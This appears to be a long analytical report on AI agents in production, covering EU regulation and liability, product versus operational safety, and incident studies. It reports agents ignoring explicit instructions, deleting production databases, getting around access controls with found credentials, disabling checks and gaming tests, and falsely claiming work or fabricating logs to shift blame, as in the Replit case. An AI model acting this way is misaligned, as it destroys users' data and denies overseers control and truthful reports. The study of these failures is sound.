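An agent isn't high-risk merely because it runs important servers. Annex III covers only specified uses of AI in critical infrastructure, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out. The relevant entry covers systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The retailer's payment agent appears to fall outside this entry, both because an online shop is not one of these sectors and because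 the agent is meant to keep payments working, rather than to serve as a safety component.

The classification of an agent working in one of these sectors depends on the definition of a safety component, which the European Union rewrote in 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new provision excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as automation, service efficiency and performance optimisation, but a further provision still includes them if their failure would endanger health and safety.

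An agent that shifts traffic between a cloud company's servers would normally fall under the exclusion for automation and efficiency. An agent that detects overheating in the same data centre and triggers the fire suppression system is a safety component, because the provider intends it to prevent harm. A water company's agent that restarts the computers controlling chlorination is harder to classify. Its supplier may advertise it purely as automation, but it is still a safety component if a bad restart could make drinking water unsafe.

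Damage to property is an unclear case. The general definition refers to the health and safety of "persons or property", but the provision that brings automation systems back into scope refers only to health and safety. So an agent sold for automation that could burn out a transformer without endangering anybody might or might not be covered.

A provider can also argue that its system poses no significant risk, even though Annex III lists the use. It must then document this assessment before sale and register the system, and authorities may ask to see the assessment. Providers of infrastructure agents that are high-risk under Annex III carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Under that annex, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require assessment by an independent body. The amended Act's codes for classifying assessment bodies' expertise include agentic AI, but this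 does not make agents high-risk.

The AI Act therefore leaves most businesses to run their agents largely as they choose. An agent that deleted a retailer's entire order history could ruin the company, but it would probably not be classed as high-risk, so the detailed duties on oversight, logs and suspension would not apply to it.

### Who can claim when an agent destroys data

The EU's new product liability rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. They extend to AI systems and to software that customers use over the internet, according to *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules by hosting an agent on its own servers.

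Only individuals, not companies, have a right to compensation under the European Union's Directive. Another party can bring a claim only by taking over an injured person's right or acting on that person's behalf. The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes.

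Suppose a defective agent damages a laptop that a photographer uses both for work and at home. The laptop qualifies as property under the Directive because its use is not exclusively professional. If the agent also erases her family photographs and her clients' wedding pictures, she can claim only for the family photographs. A portrait of her children that she also uses to advertise her studio probably falls outside the Directive. The original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), would have covered the portrait because it excluded only data used exclusively for professional purposes.

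A retailer whose agent wipes its order database has no claim under the Directive, because it is a company and because it used the data professionally. A self-employed trader is not a company but would still have no claim, because of the professional use. The retailer's customers may not be able to claim either. A double charge costs them money without damaging their property or destroying their data, so it does not appear to be a type of damage that the Directive covers.

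The retailer must rely on its contract with the supplier and on other national law, such as negligence rules, which the Directive leaves in place. The important contract terms cover what the supplier promised, whether it excluded liability for lost data, and which side had to keep backups. Contracts may also cap damages. Suppose the retailer pays €2,000 a month for the agent, its contract caps damages at twelve months' fees, and the lost orders cost it €600,000. It could recover at most €24,000, or 4% of its loss, unless national law overrides the cap. The Directive forbids terms that limit compensation to an injured person, but this does not protect a company claiming for its own loss.

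A private individual is in a better position. If a storage company gives a defective agent excessive access and it deletes a family's photographs, the storage company's carelessness does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the family, even though both the defect and the carelessness contributed to the loss. The family must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if the family shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, a court must presume a defect, though the manufacturer may try to rebut this. The Directive covers only certain kinds of damage, which exclude most of what a business loses when an agent fails.

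### Why a safe product does not guarantee safe operation

The case for treating operational safety as a separate subject rests on three premises:

1. Businesses can run the same product with different access rights, data and supervision.
2. These differences change how likely harm is and how severe it can be.
3. A finding that the product is safe covers its intended and foreseeable use, not every combination of rights, data and supervision that a business might choose.

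It follows that a safe product does not guarantee safe operation.

The first premise is plainly true of agents, whose owners decide which tools and credentials to connect. A hypothetical example shows how large the effect in the second premise can be. Two retailers buy the same agent, which performs 200 rollbacks a year for each of them and picks the wrong service once in every 1,000 rollbacks, an average of 0.2 times a year per retailer. Rolling back the wrong service costs €50,000 on all 50 of a retailer's servers and €1,000 on a single server.

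The first retailer lets the agent change one server at a time and has an engineer review each rollback, which catches four wrong choices in five. The second lets it change every server without review. Their expected annual losses are:

First retailer: 0.2 × 0.2 × €1,000 = €40

Second retailer: 0.2 × €50,000 = €10,000

The agent is equally accurate at both companies, but the second retailer's expected loss is 250 times as large. Whether an expected loss of €10,000 is acceptable depends on the business, but it would be odd to tolerate it as readily as one of €40.

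The third premise is easier to dispute. A supplier can foresee that some customers will grant too much access, so a strict regulator could require an agent to be safe even then. Meeting this standard would guarantee a good deal about the agent's safety in operation. But the supplier would have to make the agent harmless even with an administrator's credentials. That probably means preventing it from making most changes, which would leave it of little use to a business that bought it to repair servers. In practice, the supplier can warn against broad credentials, ship the agent with narrow ones and make dangerous settings difficult to switch on, but the business still chooses the final settings.

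### Judging a product in its context

Safety engineers may object that any competent assessment considers how people will use a product. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli explain that their profession has always focused on the product in its operational context. They give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they begin work. On this view, a proper product safety assessment already covers operational safety, and nobody should call the robot safe without stating where it will work.

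The objection is right when a product's maker knows where it will be used, but weaker when the product is sold to customers with very different systems. Car makers have a method for assessing a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into, but McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to each wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to the rear axle and each front wheel. Analysing every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A supplier of agents faces far more arrangements, because every customer has its own programs, credentials and staff.

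Makers of general-purpose models go further and assess most risks without a specific application in mind. They test what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and how easily people can get around its safeguards. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to bypass safeguards sometimes succeeded in tens of per cent of trials, while traditional engineers may aim for less than one unsafe failure in a million hours. They add that, even with this gap, whether the risk is acceptable depends on how the model is used.

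Even engineers who assess products in context treat that work as separate from operating them. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), calls for a safety case specific to a given application and environment. It covers the work done before deployment but not the later work, which it calls operational safety management. A safety case for the payment agent might assume that an engineer is on call every night and that the database has a separate backup. After deployment, only the retailer can keep those assumptions true.

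The objection therefore refines the distinction, but the distinction still holds. Operational safety concerns the context in which a system is actually used, rather than the expected context that product safety normally covers. When the two contexts match, the retailer can learn a great deal from a good product assessment, but somebody has to keep checking that they still match.

### Duties that move into the product

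A second difficulty arises when nobody supervises the system. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that removing the human driver transfers the driver's duties to the vehicle. An aircraft's designer may set its weather limits, but the pilot decides not to fly when the weather is dangerous. A driverless car has to recognise such limits itself, refuse to start a journey outside them, and respond acceptably if a sudden storm takes it beyond them. It must also cope with situations its designers didn't list, fit in with other road users and obey traffic law.

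An autonomous system can cause harm by stopping. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Some vehicles had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely, and they got in the way of fire engines. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through a software release can leave the retailer's servers running two incompatible versions.

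Koopman and Widen propose wider definitions to deal with this. ISO 26262, an international standard for the electronics of road vehicles, limits harm to physical injury or damage to people's health. Koopman and Widen would also count damage to property, the system itself and society as losses, and would require engineers to manage safety throughout the system's life. Under those definitions, much of what the comparison table lists under operational safety would become part of product design.

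For an agent that works without an engineer, they are largely right. The supplier should build in checks for whether another change is already under way, limits on how many servers the agent can alter, and a safe halt (a way to stop in a known, harmless state). These features can't cover everything. Koopman and Widen say that machine learning systems struggle to notice when something important was missing from their training, such as a construction worker in yellow clothing if few people in the training data wore yellow. An agent may similarly fail to notice that a database with an unfamiliar name holds the only copy of the company's invoices. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024), from the York group, calls it unrealistic to assume that autonomous systems always stay within their intended conditions.

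Some decisions also remain with people, however capable the product is. Of the 74 incidents reported by the San Francisco fire department, 11 took place around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district with many emergency calls. The robotaxi companies chose to keep testing there. The retailer likewise decides whether its agent may work during the busiest sale of the year. Koopman and Widen themselves allow a safety case to make human operators responsible for enforcing operating limits where appropriate.

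Their argument does show that the boundary between product safety and operational safety moves as supervision decreases. An agent may be a safe product provided an engineer reviews every change. If the retailer then removes the engineer, it changes how it operates the agent and also gives the agent a job that the supplier may not have designed it to do alone.

### Suppliers that also run the agent

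The distinction between operational and product safety is hardest to apply to an agent that runs on its supplier's servers. The supplier may replace the underlying model overnight, watch for faults throughout the day and switch off a feature for every customer within minutes. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety work concentrated on the decision to deploy and scrutinised later updates less, while makers of general-purpose models have to handle much faster change. A supplier that changes an agent's behaviour while the agent is repairing a customer's production systems is taking part in that customer's operations.

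The liability rules already reflect this to some extent. Under the European Union's Directive, a manufacturer that can supply updates retains control of its product after the sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from an update within its control or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. A hosted agent may never leave its supplier's control.

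This objection holds against any division that ends product safety at the sale and starts operational safety afterward, because the supplier can still change the retailer's operational risk after the sale. Suppose the supplier installs a new model overnight, while the retailer's staff are asleep. The payment agent has the same credentials but may now choose different actions, and the retailer's tests from last month covered only the old model.

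But the supplier still lacks some of the information and authority it would need to run the agent safely without the retailer. It can see that a command failed, but it may not know that the retailer's backup failed an hour earlier. It can stop its own service, but it usually can't decide which of the retailer's employees may approve a refund or how long a database credential should last.

Each duty should therefore fall to the company that makes the relevant decision, whether or not it made the software. The supplier should answer for the model version, the timing of updates and how quickly it withdraws a faulty release. The retailer should answer for credentials, backups and supervision. If the retailer pays the supplier to manage those too, the supplier takes on both sets of duties. Otherwise the contract should require advance notice of updates, so the retailer can test a new version on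 a copy of the payment service before giving that version live credentials.

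## How agents fail in production

Suppliers and deployers can only divide the work of preventing failures if they know what agents get wrong. Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from Al Hasan and Biswas, who studied complaints about AI coding tools posted on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and report faults. Coding agents often work on a developer's computer rather than on live systems, but they run commands and change configuration files, as the retailer's payment agent does, and some also set up cloud services.

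### How the researchers found 547 failures

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 19 AI coding systems and dropped six because most GitHub issue reports about them concerned matters such as interface bugs rather than the underlying model's behaviour. The other 13 had 16,586 reports. Three language models voted on each report, which cut the number to 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547 safety failures, about 3.3% of the original number. They rejected set-up errors, feature requests and bugs that had no effect on operations.

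The reviewers labelled each failure with one or more of 33 risk types. To check that they applied the labels in the same way, the first author compared his labels with those of the two other reviewers on samples of 30 and 39 issues. Agreement was 0.93 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The labels are therefore consistent, although they can be no more accurate than the complaints themselves. The ten commonest types were:

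| Risk type | What the agent does | Failures | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Ignores an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | Permanently deletes data, code or system files without authorisation | 134 | 24.5% |
| Authorisation bypass | Gets around an access control | 100 | 18.3% |
| Contextual forgetting | Loses track of the state of the work or of earlier instructions | 89 | 16.3% |
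| Deception | Claims an action without evidence of having taken it | 86 | 15.7% |
| Fabrication | Produces false evidence, such as an invented log | 53 | 9.7% |
| False assurance | Presents a flawed or unchecked solution as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
| Secrets leakage | Exposes passwords, keys or other sensitive data | 44 | 8.0% |
| Insecure practice | Writes working code with a security weakness | 41 | 7.5% |
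| Inconsistency | Describes its work in a way that does not match the work | 34 | 6.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many failures have several labels.

The reviewers also graded severity from 1 to 5. They rated 150 failures critical (level 5), meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 high (level 4), meaning severe harm that takes a lot of manual work to repair. Together these make up nearly 60% of the failures. The scale suits individual developers better than large companies. For example, the $2,400 cloud bill is critical on this scale, but a bank probably wouldn't consider it critical.

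The most common consequence was a damaged or degraded system, in 411 cases. Users lost data in 170 cases, suffered a security breach in 101, lost money in 48, lost a working feature in 18, and faced a legal or compliance risk in 11.

More than 65% of the failures arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. Bug fixing accounted for 125 constraint violations and 77 destructive operations, and set-up work accounted for 90 violations and 65 destructive operations. Severity was rated high or critical for 65.1% of bug-fixing failures and 68.4% of set-up failures. Writing documentation produced 46 failures and optimising code produced 18, and more than half of these were at the three lower severity levels.

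Al Hasan and Biswas attributed 244 cases to the agent putting the main task ahead of the user's restrictions, and 141 to its failure to recognise that something was important to security. They attributed another 136 to false beliefs about the system, 134 to misconfigured tools and 122 to shortcuts that satisfied a test without solving the problem. These figures are less reliable than the counts of what happened, because public complaints rarely include a full record of the agent's steps. The researchers also tried to separate faults in the model from faults in the software around it, but they examined only 15 cases, attributing nine to the model and six to the software.

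### The limits of self-reported failures

Nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the 547 failures. Suppose developers asked agents to fix 100,000 bugs and write 10,000 pieces of documentation, and reported 200 failures in bug fixing and 40 in documentation. Bug fixing would have five times as many reported failures, but its failure rate would be 0.2%, compared with 0.4% for documentation.

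Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate how likely an agent is to fail at a given task, but they also state that the risk of catastrophic failure rises with the agent's freedom to change its environment. This is plausible, since an agent that can only read files can't delete them, but a collection of complaints isn't enough to establish it.

They also conclude that agents rarely fail safely, but their method made this finding almost inevitable. Developers have little reason to complain when an agent stops and asks for help, and the reviewers discarded bugs with no operational effect, so the collection contains mainly failures that did harm or nearly did.

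It also leaves out most failures inside companies, which tend to deal with them privately. Popular tools such as Claude Code dominate it because they have many users and busy issue pages. Few complaints record the model's version, so it is hard to tell which failures no longer occur in newer models. Labels for contextual forgetting fell from 22 in September 2025 to five in January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models able to handle longer texts may explain the fall, but they can't confirm it.

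A business can still use the study as a checklist of hazards, because every failure it lists has actually happened. The following sections describe the failures that matter most for live systems.

### Acting on a stale or wrong picture of the system

An agent knows a live system only through the text it has read, such as files, logs and command results. That text doesn't update when the system changes. In one reported issue, an agent relied on eight-day-old project notes without checking the production code. It concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild a feature that already existed. Deleting that code would have broken the production system.

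A model can also invent a fact, such as a database table that does not exist, and then act on it. Agents have trouble detecting stale and invented facts because both look like ordinary text in the material they work from. Long sessions make this worse. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 105 failures to agents that lost track of the system's true state as that material grew.

An engineer can spot the problem in the agent's log. If the agent proposes a change without first reading the affected part of the live system during the same task, it is working from memory or from notes. The retailer could use a script that reads the current release number immediately before any rollback and cancels the rollback if the number differs from the one in the agent's proposal.

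### Breaking an explicit constraint

One developer asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It also added a software library without checking that the library worked on that platform, which crashed the service and forced the developer to do an emergency rollback.

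The agent could make the forbidden edit because the instruction was only text, one of many inputs that influenced the model's output, and no other program blocked the edit. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that prohibitions drop out of a model's attention when it processes complicated code, but this is conjecture because they did not examine the inside of any model. Whatever the cause, an instruction can't serve as an access control. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything.

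Some constraints are easy to check automatically. If an agent may only add code, a script can compare the files before and after its work and raise an alarm if any existing line is missing. An instruction to "be careful with the payment service" is too vague for a script to check, so a business that wants to detect violations has to write its constraints in terms of particular files, commands or servers.

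### Exceeding access rights

An agent exceeds its access rights when it gets around a barrier or uses authority that nobody meant it to have. In one of the 100 authorisation bypasses, an agent meant to work in one directory changed the source files of a separate project outside it.

In another case, a developer asked an agent to find out why a service was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, found secret keys in a configuration file and sent them with a request, which exposed them in the logs of an outside service. An agent trying to complete a task may treat a refusal as another error to work around, whereas a human engineer would normally understand that finding a key does not give them permission to use it.

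Access logs can reveal this behaviour, typically as a refused request followed soon afterwards by a successful one that uses another route or credential. Engineers can see this pattern only if the agent has its own identity. If it borrows a developer's credentials, the log shows the developer reading the files.

### Destroying data

During an eight-hour session, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that did not work. The user wrote that this compromised 23 days of development. Destructive operations were the second most common type of failure, but none of the 185 research papers that Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed had studied them.

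Agents often destroy data while trying to repair something. Deleting a faulty component removes its error message, so the deletion can look like progress. An agent may also choose the wrong target. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that an agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a start-up, and wrote afterwards that it had not checked whether other environments shared the storage it deleted.

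A change that removes much more than it adds can be a sign of trouble. In the eight-hour session, the agent removed about six lines for every line it wrote. Legitimate clean-up looks similar, so the amount deleted has to be compared with what the task requires. This check is far more useful before the command runs. For example, if the retailer asks its agent to remove 200 expired discount codes and the agent's command would delete 40,000 rows, something is wrong.

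### Failing to halt

An agent should stop when it has completed its task or can't complete it safely. Al Hasan and Biswas found only two cases of endless repetition, including one in which an agent kept trying and failing to read files and ran into usage limits. They found 14 cases in which an agent exhausted a computer's resources. In one, the agent saw that a process was using 401% of a processor, roughly the full capacity of four cores, and responded by starting more servers in the background.

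Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, reproduced endless repetition in a laboratory. In one run, an agent asked to calculate the average profit from a file found the correct answer within the first few turns, then repeated the calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit. They argue that such an agent has no separate record of what it has finished, so the model must work this out each time from a growing text.

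Yu and colleagues treat three identical tool calls in a row as the sign of a loop. Their experiment used only four tasks and older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it explains the fault but doesn't show how common it is today. In production, the rule would also need an exception for agents that are waiting, such as one that checks every 30 seconds whether a rollback has finished. A time limit is a better way to supervise such an agent.

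Agents that can't solve a problem may also keep changing things, which is more dangerous than repeating a harmless calculation. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 155 unauthorised modifications during bug fixing and another 155 during set-up. An engineer can spot this when the number of changes grows but the fault stays the same. If the payment agent has tried three remedies in ten minutes and payments still take ten seconds, it should stop and call someone.

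### Claiming work that was not done

In the case of the patched live service, the developer pointed out the unauthorised change. The agent replied that it had restored the configuration file and that a comparison showed no differences, but the changes were still there. Al Hasan and Biswas call an unsupported claim like this "deception" and reserve "fabrication" for cases with forged evidence. In one such case, an agent whose changes had caused a crash invented a history of code changes to shift the blame. The researchers use both terms to describe what an agent wrote, and make no claim about its intentions.

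A model writes the report on its work the same way it writes any other text, and nothing forces that report to match what the tools did. A report can also be accurate but misleading. In one case, an agent made an error message go away by disabling the check that produced it. The program then ran without reporting an error, although the fault was still there.

Al Hasan and Biswas add their counts for deception, fabrication and false assurance to get 189, but the three labels overlap, so the number of separate failures may be smaller. Their breakdown of behaviour by task lists 60 fabrications during bug fixing alone, while their main table lists 53 for all tasks, so they must have used different counting rules for the two.

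To detect a false claim, someone has to compare the agent's report with a record the agent doesn't write. The retailer should believe that a rollback is complete when its deployment software lists the old release as running. A log pasted into the agent's message isn't enough, because the agent may have made it up.

An agent's confession is also weak evidence of why it failed, because the agent usually writes it after an angry user has told it what went wrong. Several complaints quote an agent admitting that it took shortcuts or tried to blame the user, and Al Hasan and Biswas use these admissions when they explain causes.

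### Corrupting data silently

Only ten of the 547 failures involved data corruption. In one, a file-writing tool damaged characters outside the basic English set, such as box-drawing symbols. The low number is not very reassuring, because people can only report corruption they have noticed.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures the errors that language models introduce when they edit documents. The three Microsoft researchers collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They wrote pairs of editing tasks in which the second task reverses the first. For example, a model had to split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back into one in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result is the same as the original.

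Each model carried out ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on the same document. Every edit began in a new session, so the model could not remember the original. The researchers then scored how closely the final document matched the original:

score after 20 edits = similarity(original document, document after 10 round trips)

The similarity measure was different for each field and compared meaning rather than wording. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score considerably. The results for the three strongest of the 19 models, in per cent, were:

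| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 |

These three lost 25% on average, and all 19 models together lost 50% on average. The score gives more weight to important details, so a 25% loss does not mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

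Large errors, which Laban and colleagues defined as drops of at least ten points in a single round trip, caused about 80% of the total loss, so individual runs did not decline as steadily as the averages suggest. The models often completed one round trip almost perfectly and then did serious damage in another. This makes spot checks unreliable. If one of ten round trips causes the damage, an engineer who reviews the changes from two at random has only a one-in-five chance of picking the damaging one.

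Models did worse on longer documents and longer jobs. GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of a document of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) after 20 edits, but only 59.9% of a document of 10,000 tokens. In a separate trial of 100 edits, the score of the best model tested fell below 60% and was still dropping.

The models also generally did better with code and database designs than with ordinary prose, and 17 of the 19 handled Python code without loss. An agent that edits server settings may therefore do better than the overall averages. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met the researchers' 98% standard in only 11 of the 52 fields.

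The test was harder than much operational work in one respect, because its tasks required in-depth changes to a document, sometimes restructuring all of it, while a typical configuration change alters a line or two. In the main experiment, the models also had to reproduce the entire document with every edit. When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for editing files and running code, scores fell by another six points on average, though the researchers note that a more refined agent might do better. Newer models would probably do better too, since GPT-5.4 scored 71.5%, compared with 14.7% for GPT-4o, released 16 months earlier.

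The easiest way to notice silent corruption is to check quantities that should not change. When an agent reorganises a set of accounts, for example, the number of entries and the total amount should stay the same. Checking only the number of entries is not enough. It can reveal lost content, which was the main failure in weaker models, but the strongest models mostly kept the content and introduced errors into it.

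### Running up cost

The study contains only two cases in which an agent set up far more computing capacity than the task needed. One led to the $2,400 bill, for a dataset of just 35 megabytes. In that case, the agent also created duplicate services and storage accounts without warning the developer.

An oversized database still works, so it produces no error for the agent to correct. Unless the agent looks up the price, it will see no sign that the choice was bad. The cost does appear in the billing system. At $375 a month, the database costs about $12.50 a day, so a spending alert set at $20 would have reached the developer on the second day rather than after six months.

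### Cascades between automated systems

Several automated systems can each follow their own rules and still cause a failure together, as happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to a hidden defect in conventional automation and does not mention an AI agent. The outage is relevant because agents will increasingly work alongside such automation and each other.

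DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates a service's name into the network addresses of the computers behind it. One program, the Planner, regularly drew up new lists of addresses. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the lists into use. The failure happened in four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the list in use, and then met unusually long delays.
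2. In the meantime, the Planner produced many newer lists, and a second Enactor put one of them into use.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newer list with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted very old lists, including the one that had just come back into use.

DynamoDB's domain name in that region no longer resolved to any addresses, so programs could not open new connections to it. The deletion also left the records in a state that the automation could not repair, so engineers had to correct them by hand. The fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had found the source by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

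By then the failure had spread to EC2, which rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software needs DynamoDB to regularly renew its connection with each physical server. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many connections at once that they expired before it could finish, and it queued the failed attempts again. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began limiting new work and restarting selected machines.

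New virtual servers then started without complete network settings, which caused a third problem. Automated health checks on working equipment alternately failed and passed, repeatedly taking it out of service and putting it back. At 9:36 a.m. the engineers switched off part of this automation, which brought the healthy equipment back into use. The event lasted about 14 and a half hours.

The retailer's payment agent could repeat the first mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose it checks which release is running, waits five minutes for the engineer's approval and then rolls back. If a colleague installs a corrected release during those five minutes, the agent will remove it. To prevent this, the agent has to check the release immediately before rolling back, and nothing else should be able to change the release between the check and the rollback.

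A setting or server that keeps switching between two states is one sign of a cascade. Two systems may be undoing each other's work or, as in the AWS outage, one system may be acting on unreliable health checks. AWS says its monitoring detected the health check problem at 6:52 a.m., 82 minutes after customers' connection errors began.

### Counts of incidents in companies

Public complaints about coding tools are weak evidence about businesses, and most figures on businesses come from companies with something to sell. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* analysed more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and identified 344 verified cases relevant to companies. In 188 of them, an AI system caused direct harm without an outside attacker. Cyera sells protection against such incidents, including Agent Guardian and AI Runtime Protection, so it benefits if customers find these figures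 alarming.

Cyera's results resemble the academic ones in some respects. РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the research, gives 137 cases of real damage, 65 of them from deleted data. It adds that the agent nearly always had access to a command line or a code repository and didn't ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands. It also attributes an outage of about 13 hours to an internal AWS agent. That outage is separate from the one in October 2025.

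The two collections aren't independent evidence, because Cyera also drew on GitHub issues and some cases may appear in both. Their totals can't be compared either, because Al Hasan and Biswas included failures on a single developer's computer, while Cyera counted only cases relevant to companies and covered a wider range of sources. Neither total measures how often agents fail, since both collections were built from reports of problems.

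Surveys can give an incident rate, but only per company. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Token Security, 65% of organisations had experienced an incident related to AI agents within a year (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*). Another Cloud Security Alliance survey put the figure at 47%. The gap of 18 percentage points suggests that the result depends heavily on whom the researchers ask and what they count as an incident.

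Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a still higher figure from a third survey, by the security company Trellix. In it, 95% of 600 security chiefs linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to at least one insider incident, meaning one that involves someone or something with legitimate access. The article notes that this figure doesn't measure how many incidents were serious. Among companies with insider incidents, AI and other autonomous systems accounted for 28% of them on average, careless people for 43% and deliberate abuse for 29%.

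Even these shares don't show whether an agent is safer than an employee, because the survey doesn't report how much work each did. A company can calculate an error rate for its own agent, since the logs also record the actions that went well. If the payment agent has carried out 400 rollbacks and chosen the wrong service twice, its error rate so far is 0.5%, which the retailer can compare with its engineers' record.

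## Disputed incidents and who was at fault

To calculate its agent's error rate, a company first has to decide which errors to attribute to the agent. Suppliers and customers often disagree about this after a serious incident, since each can protect its product or reputation by blaming the other. Four incidents between July 2025 and October 2026 led to public disputes over who was at fault.

### Replit's agent and a live database

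Replit sells a service in which customers describe a program in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing it in what NDTV describes as a 12-day coding experiment. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything. SFist (2025) reproduces his post of 18 July, in which he accuses the agent of deleting "our entire database" during the freeze.

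The agent was working on a development version of the program, but it could also change the production database. Leo's Lightbulbs, a newsletter, reports that the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, then invented about 4,000 user accounts. It also reports that Lemkin had told the agent eleven times not to touch production. A newsletter is weak evidence for such exact figures, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

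The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But Lemkin wrote in a later post, which LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback did work. If he had relied on the agent's statement, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund, promised a postmortem and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Fortune (2025) reports that the company was also working on a planning-only mode to let customers discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Lemkin asked how anyone could use such a tool in production if it ignored all orders. The Stack called the affair a storm in a teacup and criticised Lemkin for accepting the agent's claim about the rollback.

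### An AWS service and the Kiro agent

In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times linked it to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to Reuters, the newspaper reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours, that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the servers, software and settings on which a service runs.

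TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. PC Gamer quotes one of them as saying that the engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". AWS has kept its internal report on the cause private.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI as the story claims". It said that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and that it now requires peer review for production access. It told The Stack that the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions attached to a user or program) that was broader than expected. In its reply, Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted, what Kiro did or how the engineers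 restored the service.

Amazon also told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. Presumably, someone had either changed that setting or approved the deletion. Amazon's public statements are consistent with either.

Amazon accepted that the AI tool Kiro was involved but, The Decoder reports, called this "a coincidence", so the dispute is about who was at fault. The parties also disagree about a second incident that the Financial Times reported. Amazon first said that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and its published reply called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the second event affected only an internal system outside AWS.

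### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It runs its systems on computers rented from Railway, a hosting company. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the PocketOS production database on Friday 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing).

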